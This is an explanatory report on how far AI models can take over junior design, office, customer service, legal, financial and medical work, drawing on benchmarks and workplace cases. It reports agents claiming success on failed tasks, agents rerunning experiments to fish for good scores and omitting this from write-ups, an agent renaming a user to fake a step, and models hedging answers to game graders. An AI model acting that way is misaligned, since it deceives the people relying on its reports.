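A real render is useful to a client because it shows the room as measured. If the bath and the basin fit in the 3D model, they should fit in the house. GPT-5.5's picture shows a pleasant bathroom that may not fit between the client's walls, and a client who approved it might order tiles and fittings. If a junior presented a picture like this as a render, a studio would probably treat it as dishonest. Supervision also takes longer, because a senior has to check the 3D file behind every picture.

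The faults in Fable 5's ring are much subtler than the empty files and eight-second videos of 2025. This is progress, but it doesn't reduce reviewers' work in proportion, because they need some knowledge of jewellery to spot a faulty prong but not to notice that a video is only eight seconds long.

### Epoch's two charts

Epoch AI found a similar split within a single kind of task when it tested models on its own staff's work. For one graphic, the models received many examples of Epoch's style. Hong and colleagues report that Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart with too much information to get its point across. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

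Yet the same model draws basic charts well enough that Epoch has partly automated them. Somebody has usually chosen the numbers for a basic chart beforehand. For the graphic, Fable had to decide what readers needed to see and leave out the rest, and it didn't learn to do that from the examples. Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem, since none met Epoch's standard in Hong's November follow-up.

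### Advertising images and web pages

Models could make images for advertisements early on. Advertisements and logos were among the few projects in which the 2025 agents matched the professionals on the Remote Labor Index. Generated pictures may also have helped the AI's phone advertisement win in the experiment by Meguellati and colleagues.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* is less favourable to the models. Pairs of people made better images than people who worked with GPT-4o, though this didn't get them more clicks. GPT-4o is an old model, and the result might not hold with current image generators.

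Most of the new tests for interfaces and 3D scenes compare models with each other. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) describes a ranking based on 55 tasks in which models build interactive 3D scenes. In November, Fable 5.2 led Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 67 points, which on the usual Elo scale means a judge would prefer Fable's scene about 60% of the time. Like GDPval-AA, the ranking includes no human work.

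MindStudio, a company that sells AI software, compared websites that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had each designed in one attempt. It preferred Astra's dashboards, data graphics, games and editorial pages, and Fable's music interfaces and more experimental designs. A vendor's blog is weak evidence about which model is better, but its description of their default styles is more useful to an employer. According to MindStudio, Astra tends towards the polished look of business software, while Fable's designs are more casual and odd. A client with its own style wants neither, so somebody has to steer the model away from its default, as with copy.

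### The design tasks that models have taken over

Zieminski's icons help to explain which tasks employers can hand over. Six of the eight passed. If each icon had an independent 75% chance of passing, a full set of eight would pass only about 10% of the time (0.75⁸). But on the same assumptions, a marketer who needs one good banner and asks for eight versions will almost certainly get at least one that is good enough, and can throw the rest away.

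Making variants of an advertisement is an easy task to give to a model. So is making stock images, because a picture of a generic office doesn't have to match a particular one, though a generator can't replace a photograph of the client's staff or a real event. Simple charts are also easy if someone has already chosen the data.

Resizing is easier still, because the design already exists. Venngage, which sells design software, lists resizing among the repetitive jobs worth automating, along with applying brand colours, removing backgrounds and exporting files. It estimates that the design itself is only half the work, though it has an interest in making the other half look large. Design programs could do some of these jobs before language models, but which program takes them over makes little difference to a junior who spends much of the week on them.

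People still do the work when several files have to be consistent with each other, when someone will build or manufacture from the file, or when the design has to match a style the client recognises but can't fully describe. Designers also still choose what to leave out of a graphic, at least when it has to meet Epoch's standard.

It is harder to judge how well models handle revisions. Zieminski's poster and logo needed only one round of revisions, but the corrections were specific, such as a wrong dash or a hidden label. Clients also give vaguer feedback, such as that a design should feel warmer or that they'll know the right one when they see it. The Remote Labor Index leaves out contact with clients, so it can't show how an agent would handle weeks of such comments.

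Some clients evidently start with a model and then need a person to finish the job. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) reports that The Guardian found a sharp rise in advertisements for people to repair AI output, and that freelancers complained clients offer too little for the work. A client who thinks the design is nearly finished will expect to pay only for a touch-up, but a designer who receives a flat picture may have to rebuild it from scratch to make it editable.

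## Which routine office and customer service tasks can models take over?

Junior office staff answer customers, update records, book meetings, fill in spreadsheets, match invoices to orders, summarise discussions and do the first round of research for other people's reports. Nearly all of this depends on the company's existing records and rules. Models have the most trouble with design when the result has to fit something that already exists, and most office work has the same constraint.

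Some of these tasks produce one document, which a colleague reads before anyone acts on it. Others require changes to several systems, such as a customer database, a calendar and an accounts program, under company rules about who may change what. Most office jobs include both kinds.

| Work | Ends in a document | Ends in changed records |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | A draft reply for a colleague to send | A refund, a new address or a cancelled order |
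| Meetings | A summary of what people agreed | Bookings in six people's calendars |
| Invoices | A list of invoices that don't match an order | An approved payment and an updated supplier record |
| Sales | A report on last quarter | A deal marked as won and the right team informed |

Models already write many routine office and customer service documents well enough to use after a quick check. They have become much better at changing records during 2026, but in tests the best ones still fail about 30% to 55% of whole tasks. They also often report success when they have failed.

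### Summaries, spreadsheets and first-draft research

Models did well on GDPval tasks, most of which end in a document, but someone had already picked out the right files. In *WorkWorlds* (2026), agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria when experts had prepared the materials for each task, and 68.0% when the agents had everything an employee in that role could see. This moderate drop suggests that finding the right file is an obstacle but not the main one.

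For spreadsheets, an employer also needs to know whether the model will get the same task right every time. Artificial Analysis's data analysis test, AA-AnalystAgent, asks each of 80 questions five times and counts a question as solved only if all five answers are correct. A model with a 90% chance of being right on each attempt would solve only about 59% of the questions (0.9⁵) if its errors were random. If a monthly figure is wrong one month in ten, somebody has to check it every month.

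Summaries are easier to check than research, because the reader can compare a summary with the original but doesn't know what the model's research missed. A first draft can still save an expert a lot of time, but none of the models met Epoch AI's standard for employees in tests that included short research reports.

### A task with three Meridians

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* measures whether agents can change records correctly. Zapier sells software that connects office programs, and it based the tasks on what its customers automate. Each task has its own small simulated company, with customer records, inboxes, calendars and spreadsheets. The agent gets a single request and can't ask questions. When it stops, a program checks the records and ignores what the agent said about them.

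In one published example, the company has just closed a deal with Meridian Corp, and the agent has to mark the deal as won and notify the right team. It has to work out several things for itself:

- The customer database has three deals with almost identical names.
- One spreadsheet has two exchange rates for the euro, and only the newer one is valid, so the €120,000 deal is worth $156,000 (120,000 × 1.30).
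- Another spreadsheet has two entries for the customer's tier, which decides who gets the notice. Again only the newer one counts.
- The rule about whom to notify is in an email. It also requires a message to the support team if the customer has a serious open complaint, and the complaint is under Meridian's parent company.

The program makes six checks, and the agent must pass all of them. Three confirm that the agent did not write to the wrong teams, so it can't pass by emailing everybody.

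A careful assistant could do all of these tasks in the second week of a job, but no model completed even 10% of them when Zapier published the test in April 2026. By early December, the best scores were far higher.

| Department | Best model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Gemini 4 Neon | 68% |
| Operations | Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon | 68% |
| Finance | Gemini 4 Neon | 65% |
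| Sales | Gemini 4 Neon | 59% |
| Support | Gemini 4 Carbon | 46% |
| Human resources | GPT-6.2 Astra | 43% |

Each department has about 110 tasks on average, so the gap between support and human resources could easily be chance, but the gap between support and marketing probably isn't. The order of the departments also seems unstable. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) described finance as the hardest department, with models meeting about a third of the objectives there and about 60% in support and operations. Those figures averaged all the models tested and gave credit for partly finished tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, an employer shouldn't assume that models will stay bad for long at the tasks they do badly now.

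Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* scores the same tasks more leniently, by the share of objectives a model completes without breaking business rules. The best score rose from 48.6% in July to 79.3% in late November. If broken rules are ignored, the leading models meet 94% of the objectives. Much of the remaining shortfall therefore comes from models that do what the request asked but also do something they shouldn't have.

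### Failures that look like successes

Zapier also found, in one analysis of earlier models, that agents often reported finishing jobs they had failed. This happened in 72% of the failures by Anthropic's Opus, 84% of those by GPT-5.4 and 91% of those by Google's Gemini. Some agents worked through part of a list, then summarised the task as if they had completed it. Others stopped after one search, or looked in the customer database for something that was in a spreadsheet.

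Suppose an agent gets 46 of 100 support tasks right and reports 80% of its failures as successes. It will report 89 tasks as done, and a manager who reads only those reports will miss about 43 of the 54 failures, so somebody has to check the records. Newer models may report their failures more accurately than the ones Zapier analysed, but the 80% rate would have to fall a long way before a manager could stop checking.

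Missing data causes similar trouble. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 100 kinds of professional work, including expense audits and the screening of job applications, and deliberately broke some of the tools. When the tools worked, the models completed 67.5% of tasks on average. This fell to 62.6% when tools returned obvious errors, such as a time-out, and to 53.4% when they returned incomplete data with no error message. An agent can retry after an error message, but if an accounts system returns only two of nine unpaid invoices, the agent has to detect that some are missing, and often it doesn't.

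In this test, another language model simulated each software system, which let Hu and colleagues cover many occupations easily but makes the exact percentages less reliable. The models tested also date from early 2026 or before.

### A score that has not moved since July

ServiceNow sells the software that many large companies use to run their IT help desks and personnel departments. Its researchers built a test on the same sort of system because, they argue, existing benchmarks missed how each action in office work changes the records that later steps depend on, and how access rules limit what an agent may do (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026, *ENTERPRISEOPS-GYM*).

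Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) describes its independent version of EnterpriseOps-Gym, which has more than 1,100 tasks in eight areas. In a sample task, the agent prepares for an audit by creating a folder with exactly four documents, giving two outside auditors permission to view it until a set date, and marking two IT incidents as resolved but not closed. The agent scores zero if it closes the incidents or leaves a fifth file in the folder.

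In July, Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 51%, and cost 93 cents per task. It passed 79% of the individual checks, so it had done most of the work in many of the tasks it failed. Scores were lowest in human resources (26%) and IT service management (28%), where there are many rules to follow, and higher for email (58%) and file storage (53%). Human resources also came last on Zapier's test, so the difficulty may not be specific to one benchmark.

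The top score was still 51.1% in early December, according to Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, although the firm had by then run newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. This is puzzling, given how fast scores rose on AutomationBench in the same months. Some of the tasks may have ambiguous instructions or faulty checks, which better models can't overcome, or AI companies may have trained their models on work that is more like Zapier's tasks than ServiceNow's. Either way, rapid progress on one test doesn't show that models are improving as fast at office work in general.

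### Whole days and whole projects

A junior employee's day consists of many tasks that interrupt each other. The first well-known attempt to simulate this was TheAgentCompany, which a team led by Carnegie Mellon University published in December 2024. It simulated a software company with 175 tasks, an internal chat program and colleagues played by language models. The best agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24% of the tasks. One agent couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to ask, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's.

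Agents completed a smaller share of their tasks when they had more open at once. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* describes tests of three agent systems with up to 46 tasks open at the same time. The agents completed 16.7% of tasks with 12 open and 8.7% with 46 open.

The best recent agents are much better at this. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) describes 56 simulated companies, in each of which the agent works a nine-hour day with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. Besides routine work, the agent has a project that involves several departments. Colleagues must do some parts of the project, so the agent has to ask them in time and keep track of their answers while new events arrive. The agent solves a day if it meets every responsibility and does nothing that the rules prohibit.

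Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%. Of the 18 models tested, 13 solved fewer than 20%. The choice of model matters much more here than it does for writing an email, and a company that picks a cheap model because it writes well could be disappointed.

Fable 5.2 gets through roughly two days out of three without a failure. If its chances were the same every day, it would complete a five-day week without one about 16% of the time (0.696⁵). The standard is strict, though, because a forgotten reminder counts as much as an improper payment, and plenty of competent juniors forget something on a busy day. The result does show that agents can now coordinate with other people for hours, at least when those people are simulated and reply as they should.

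Models struggle with longer projects. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* consists of four projects lasting several weeks, with 91 tasks in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. Each task requires a document based on facts scattered across thousands of files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5, the best model when the benchmark launched in June, met every requirement on 3% of tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met even half of the requirements.

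Tasks that end in a document aren't always easy. Summarising one meeting is much easier than writing a recommendation that depends on forty meetings, two of which contradict each other. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the ranking in early December, but the ranking, like GDPval-AA, only compares models with one another. The models also start each task without the work they submitted in earlier weeks, whereas a junior in the fourth week of a project remembers the first three.

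### Using software by screen and mouse

In Zapier's test, agents send commands directly to each program through its API, a connection meant for other software. Many older office programs have no API, or the company hasn't paid for it. Agents can instead operate the software as a person does, which is called computer use. The agent receives a screenshot, decides where to click or what to type, and receives a new screenshot showing the result. It repeats this until the task is finished, which can take hundreds of steps.

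Models are slow at operating desktop software and were once very unreliable at it. On OSWorld, a 2024 test with tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting, people succeeded about 72% of the time and the best model about 12%. The successor test is much harder. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and an agent must pass around 27 checkpoints per task.

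OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on this test and takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The test can be scored by the share of tasks completed in full or by the average share of checkpoints passed. Epoch AI notes that even the strongest models score low on full completion, so 72.6% is probably the average share of checkpoints passed, which gives credit for unfinished work such as an expense claim that was never filed.

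An agent that takes 75 minutes over a 96-minute task saves little time if someone has to wait for it, though it can work overnight. At 40 minutes, it is clearly faster than a person. OpenAI lists online forms, customer records and calendars among the tedious tasks that Astra can handle, and offices have long given these tasks to their newest staff. Models can now do short tasks of this kind even in software that has no connection for AI systems.

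### When AI helped customer service staff

Some of the best evidence from real workplaces comes from customer service. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 human support agents who answered questions by chat for a large software company. The company introduced a tool that read each conversation and suggested what to write next, which the agent could use, change or ignore. Because some teams got the tool months before others, the economists could compare agents who had it with similar agents who didn't yet.

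On average, agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour. Novices and less skilled agents gained most, about 30%, while the most experienced got slightly faster but their quality slipped a little. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. The developers had trained the model on past conversations, emphasizing what the best agents did, so the tool seems to have passed on some of the experts' habits to beginners. Agents who had used the tool still worked faster during outages.

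The study took place in 2020 and 2021 with a model far weaker than any current one, and the company used it only to assist workers. A 15% gain means that the same number of questions takes about 13% fewer hours (1 − 1/1.15), so the effect on jobs depends on whether the company has more questions to answer. The large gain for novices could make beginners more useful. It could also make them easier to replace, because the software already contains much of what a beginner would learn in six months, and a later version might answer customers without them.

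### Klarna and other companies that replaced staff

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, finished in under two minutes, compared with 11 for people, and reduced repeat enquiries by 25%. Most of the people who had done this work worked for outside contractors, so the loss of work didn't show up as dismissals at Klarna.

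In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again, in a trial of flexible remote work, so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the assistant, though many reports treated the change as proof that the replacement had failed. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, more than before. People took back only the cases where customers were upset or had unusual problems, and the assistant continued to handle routine questions.

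In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice system. The staff union objected that calls were increasing and that managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank withdrew all the cuts and apologised, admitting that it had misjudged whether it needed the roles. Part of its mistake was counting the calls the system took without correctly assessing the overall workload.

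Salesforce has made larger cuts. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000, with AI handling about half of customer conversations. Salesforce sells the AI product that handles these conversations, so Benioff had an incentive to present the change as a success.

No equally good independent figure exists for the share of contacts that AI resolves without a person. Klarna's two-thirds and Salesforce's half are the companies' own figures for conversations the AI *handled*, which may include customers who gave up or phoned the next day. Klarna's drop in repeat enquiries is some evidence that its customers mostly got what they wanted, but later complaints about quality show that a minority can have a bad experience even when the average is good.

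These shares also combine different kinds of request. A model that can see the account will nearly always answer "When is my payment due?" correctly. Handling a disputed refund requires changing records under the company's rules, and the best model still fails more than half the time on Zapier's support tasks. Call centres give new recruits the easy questions in their first weeks, so it is unsurprising that employment among young customer service workers is falling in payroll data, even as companies find they still need people for the harder requests.

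## Where do models fall short in specialist and high-stakes work?

Call centres keep the hard cases for people, and many professionals expect to keep their work for the same reason. A tax adviser or patent lawyer may think their work is too esoteric for a language model. "Esoteric" can mean at least three things. The work may be intellectually hard, like proving a theorem. It may be poorly documented, because few people have written down how to do it. Or it may depend on one organisation's private context, such as why a firm always values one client's buildings in an unusual way.

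Much specialist work is high-stakes, but the two don't always go together. Copying a dose from one form to another is easy, but an error can kill someone.

### Hard problems with checkable answers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 unsolved problems in mathematics. One paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

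On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are spread out. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. By djbinder's count, AI and mathematicians using it drove a six-month wave that resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

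Intellectual difficulty alone therefore no longer prevents models from working in a field. But mathematics has an unusual advantage, because a reader can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. About 42% of OpenAI's results come with a complete version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the model produced a result on only about 9% of them. That success rate would be unacceptable in a junior accountant. In mathematics the failures wasted little more than computing time, because a false proof seldom survives checking. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

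### Research without a proof to check

Epoch AI tested models on a kind of research where success is harder to verify. Each agent had to invent a new method for post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned to predict text. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compared the agents' methods with a recent one by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The agents had never seen this method and had no internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours on the specialised chips that train AI models.

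GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 about 2%, which is effectively nothing. If the human method had raised a test score from 50 to 60, Sol's would have raised it to 51.5. Sol's figure rises to 35% if we don't count how much its method slowed down training.

Both agents also made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. If chance typically moves a score by one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will score about one and a half points above the method's average. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

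Newer models had probably read about the human method during training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding it, without giving credit. Fable 5.1 also tried it but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 did not match the original paper's result even when Epoch gave it the paper's text. These agents had trouble both thinking of a new idea and carrying out a known one.

Models have also fallen short in other tests of AI research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents that worked on the same questions as a team of human researchers. The agents could do the engineering, but they ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to ask for a review and how long the paper could be. In August 2026, Prime Intellect found that none of its runs produced a fundamentally new method. In November, all five models in the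 FrontierML test fell below the target on 25 open-ended challenges, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*.

Agents do much better when they have a clear and reliable score to improve. Anthropic had agents reduce known faults in models, such as deception, as measured by safety tests, and the agents' best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers. These studies all concern AI research, so they are only indirect evidence about a junior policy analyst or market researcher. Still, an analyst's report is more like Epoch's task than like a theorem, because no program can check whether its recommendations are sound.

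### Facts that few people have written down

Models learn facts from text, so they should have learned least about subjects that people have seldom written about. It matters to an employer whether a model that lacks the facts declines to answer or makes something up. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests this with 6,000 questions drawn from academic and industry sources, adding points for correct answers and deducting them for wrong guesses. At launch, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

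The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is not the share of all answers that are false. It covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and gives the share of those on which the model guessed when it could have said that it didn't know. Artificial Analysis measured these rates in October and November 2026:

| Model | Guess rate |
|---|---|
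| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 questions out of 100. The first guesses on 59% of the remaining questions, so it gives about 24 false answers and declines to answer 16. The second guesses on 4% of them, so it gives about two false answers and declines to answer 38. More than a quarter of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with about 3% of the second's. For work on obscure subjects, a firm may do better with a model that can answer slightly fewer questions but rarely guesses.

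Web search reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a model needs enough background knowledge to search for the right thing. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a software question about "MCP", which stands for Model Context Protocol. A model that misreads it as "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong phrase.

People usually learn thinly documented work by doing it for a few months. Models may also be bad at learning this way. Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which Epoch AI had models play a complex board game, and the results suggest that models struggle to learn from experience.

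### A firm's own conventions

Some of a firm's private context is in old emails, so it is easier to study than it sounds. In September 2026, Mercor revised APEX-Agents, its test of banking, consulting and legal tasks, to see whether models would look there. The new version, described in Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*, has 240 tasks in 31 simulated workplaces. The request often leaves out a detail that the firm has already settled, and the agent has to find it in messages, spreadsheets or other documents.

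For example, a banker valuing a company might use either the median or the mean of a set of comparable companies, but would pick one. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) found that many models gave both answers, and calls this scattergunning. The original grader checked only whether the right answer appeared somewhere in the response, so hedging raised the score. The new grader gives no credit for a hedged answer.

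Models also differed in how often they looked for the convention. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the firm's communications in 93.1% of its runs, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 15%, although they had been told that useful information might be there. Kimi K3 did far better on a task when it searched. A new employee who never asked how the firm usually does things would get similar complaints, but one conversation with a manager would probably fix the problem.

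GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent of the top models, solved only 56.3% of the tasks in all four of its attempts. Fable 5.1 had the best score for a single attempt, 68.6%. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 84.2%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Comparing this with February's 30% would exaggerate the progress, because the revised version's clearer tasks also raised scores. The rise from 68.6% to 84.2% in about two months is more likely to reflect better models.

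Private context is thus a weak barrier when somebody has written it down and the agent can access it. Brand and Burnham point out that such tests still leave out a company's wider policies, processes and strategy. The tests also can't include what a partner knows about a client but would never put in an email.

### Agents' Last Exam

The broadest test of specialist work is Agents' Last Exam, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built with more than 300 experts. It covers 55 fields of computer-based work. Its tasks include calculating legal fees from a billing register under a jurisdiction's rules, laying out a circuit board, and finding out why a payment system is failing. Some require specialist software, such as a program that simulates how molten plastic flows through a mould. A grading program compares each result with a hidden reference, so a wrong answer gets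 no credit for looking good.

In June 2026 GPT-5.5 had the best score on Agents' Last Exam, 24.0%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 22.0% (The Executive Brief, *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*). On the hardest tier, the leading models fully passed less than 1% of tasks on average, according to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) by Snorkel AI, a data company that helps to fund the test. By November the best score had nearly doubled, to 45.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.6%.

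Part of that rise comes from a change of tasks, from 147 public tasks in the earlier version to 122 in the new one. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% on the old set and Astra scored 34.2%, so the change appears to account for five to eight points. Most of the remaining gain of roughly 15 points presumably comes from better models. The order at the top means little, since Gemini 4 Carbon passed 56 tasks and its nearest rivals passed 53.

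Gemini 4 Carbon scored 77.4% with partial credit. If a passed task earns full marks, the model earned about 58% of the marks on the tasks it failed. Someone who knows the field could often finish that work faster than they could redo it, but would first have to find what was wrong. The test covers the professions unevenly, with 19 tasks in business and finance, 19 in health and medicine, and only two in law.

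### Invented cases in court filings

Models sometimes invent the earlier decisions that lawyers cite to support an argument in court. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), New York lawyers filed a document citing at least six cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the New York lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

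Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,455 by 17 May 2026. By 10 October the total was 2,184, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The database grew by about five decisions a day over this period, at a nearly steady pace.

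People who represent themselves account for most of the American entries, 885 out of 1,492. Lawyers appear in 587, and their numbers have grown fast:

| Year | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many invented cases went unnoticed. Some entries record only a warning. Vaquill counted professional sanctions in 116 of the 587 entries involving lawyers. Where the court ordered a payment, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. Courts tend to be harsher when lawyers hide the mistake. In June 2026 a US federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that they might have received a lighter penalty if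 they had disclosed their use of AI.

Prosecutors and judges have made these mistakes too, not only private lawyers. In May 2026 Georgia's highest court suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and threw out a trial court's order. Charlotin records that both the prosecutor and the judge in the case had relied on fabricated decisions. Some of Charlotin's entries involve products made for lawyers rather than general chatbots. These products search a legal database and write their answers from what they find. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a test in which such tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. That test covered products from about 2024, and newer ones may do better.

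An invented case is one of the easier errors to catch, because checking whether a case exists takes a minute in a legal database and software can do it automatically. Charlotin has built a program to do this. Charlotin's database also records real cases that filings misdescribe, and catching those errors requires someone to read the decision and understand the argument. Junior lawyers have traditionally done both kinds of checking.

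Models also have trouble with whole pieces of legal work. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, had lawyers write 1,749 tasks in 24 practice areas. The grading covers finished documents, such as memos and marked-up contracts. The best model in November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 27.4%. On a separate test of four-round contract negotiation, Grok 4.7 led with 49.5%. Like GDPval, neither test includes a junior's score for comparison.

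### Accounting, consulting and finance

Mercor and Snorkel AI also test models on financial work. The scores from November 2026 vary so widely that an employer could use them to support very different conclusions.

| Work | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, consulting and corporate law tasks (APEX-Agents) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 84.2% |
| Accounting tasks in accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs | Gemini 4 Argon | 71.5% |
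| Insurance underwriting from incomplete evidence | Grok 4.7 | 30.5% |
| Financial work with evidence gathering and compliance | Grok 4.6 | 25.1% |
| Building financial models in spreadsheets | GPT-6 Astra | 15.8% |

The size of the deliverable probably explains part of the spread. In APEX-Agents 1.1, most tasks end in a short text answer, and a grader checks about four things on average. A financial model is a large spreadsheet in which one wrong link can spoil every figure that depends on it. Underwriting is difficult because the evidence is scattered and incomplete, so the agent has to decide whether it has enough to accept a risk.

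Both companies sell data that AI developers use to train models, so they benefit from tests that show models still need more training. This may influence how hard they make the tasks, but it doesn't make the scores wrong.

Even large firms with formal review procedures can let a model's errors through. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of the A$440,000 that the Australian government had paid for a report on a computer system that penalises jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had found references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected report, in which it disclosed that it had used a version of GPT-4o. The government said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

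Junior consultants typically do research and footnotes. A junior can get a reference wrong but is unlikely to invent a dozen books by accident, so a reviewer used to juniors' mistakes may not think to check whether the books exist. The outsider who noticed the invented books knew the literature.

### Medical notes and diagnoses

AI scribes listen to a doctor's conversation with a patient and draft the visit note, which the doctor corrects and signs. In a trial published in 2025, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of working. One scribe reduced the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5% compared with usual practice, and the other had no clear effect. Doctors reported that the drafts occasionally contained errors that mattered for patients' care.

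The saving is modest, and the comparison was with doctors who wrote their own notes. Some American clinics instead employ human scribes, often young people who hope to study medicine. The trial did not test whether the software does as well as scribes, but the software already produces the same kind of draft.

In diagnosis, models can do very well on difficult cases with known answers. In 2025 Microsoft researchers turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which a doctor or a model had to ask questions and order tests before naming the disease. Microsoft's system diagnosed 85.5% of cases correctly, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20%. But the doctors could not use search engines or consult colleagues, and the journal chooses puzzling cases that are very different from those a clinic usually sees.

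A study in Nairobi came much closer to everyday practice. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of Kenyan clinics, looked at almost 40,000 visits in 2025. Some clinicians had a tool that read their notes as they worked and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the tool. Patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries, and the difference could have been chance. OpenAI makes the model inside the tool, so it had an interest in the result. The clinicians still examined the patients and made every decision, so the study is evidence for using models to assist clinicians rather than replace them.

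Most of the 2026 evidence on medical work comes from tests without patients. HealthBench Professional has 525 tasks written by doctors, covering advice on care, documentation and medical research. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on it, 64.5%, in Mercor's November results. On questions about medical images, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.7% on a public set and 71.2% on Mercor's extended version with new questions. The new questions may be harder, or the public ones may have been in the training data. The lower figure is more useful to a hospital, because its own patients are not in the training data.

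### Who has to sign

In licensed professions, the law partly determines which tasks models can take over. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court vouches for it under Rule 11 of the court's procedural rules, whichever tool produced the text. Under the American Bar Association's guidance on AI, law firms' managers must also set clear policies for its use. In 2026, one US state changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Similarly, a licensed accountant signs an audit, and a licensed engineer approves the drawings for a bridge. On a test of engineering work that a licensed engineer would have to approve, the best model scored 48.3%.

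A model can't hold a licence, so these firms would still need at least one person to review the work even if the model were perfect. As in software, the reviewer is rarely a junior. A partner who properly checks and signs a motion meets the court's requirements whether an associate or a model drafted it.

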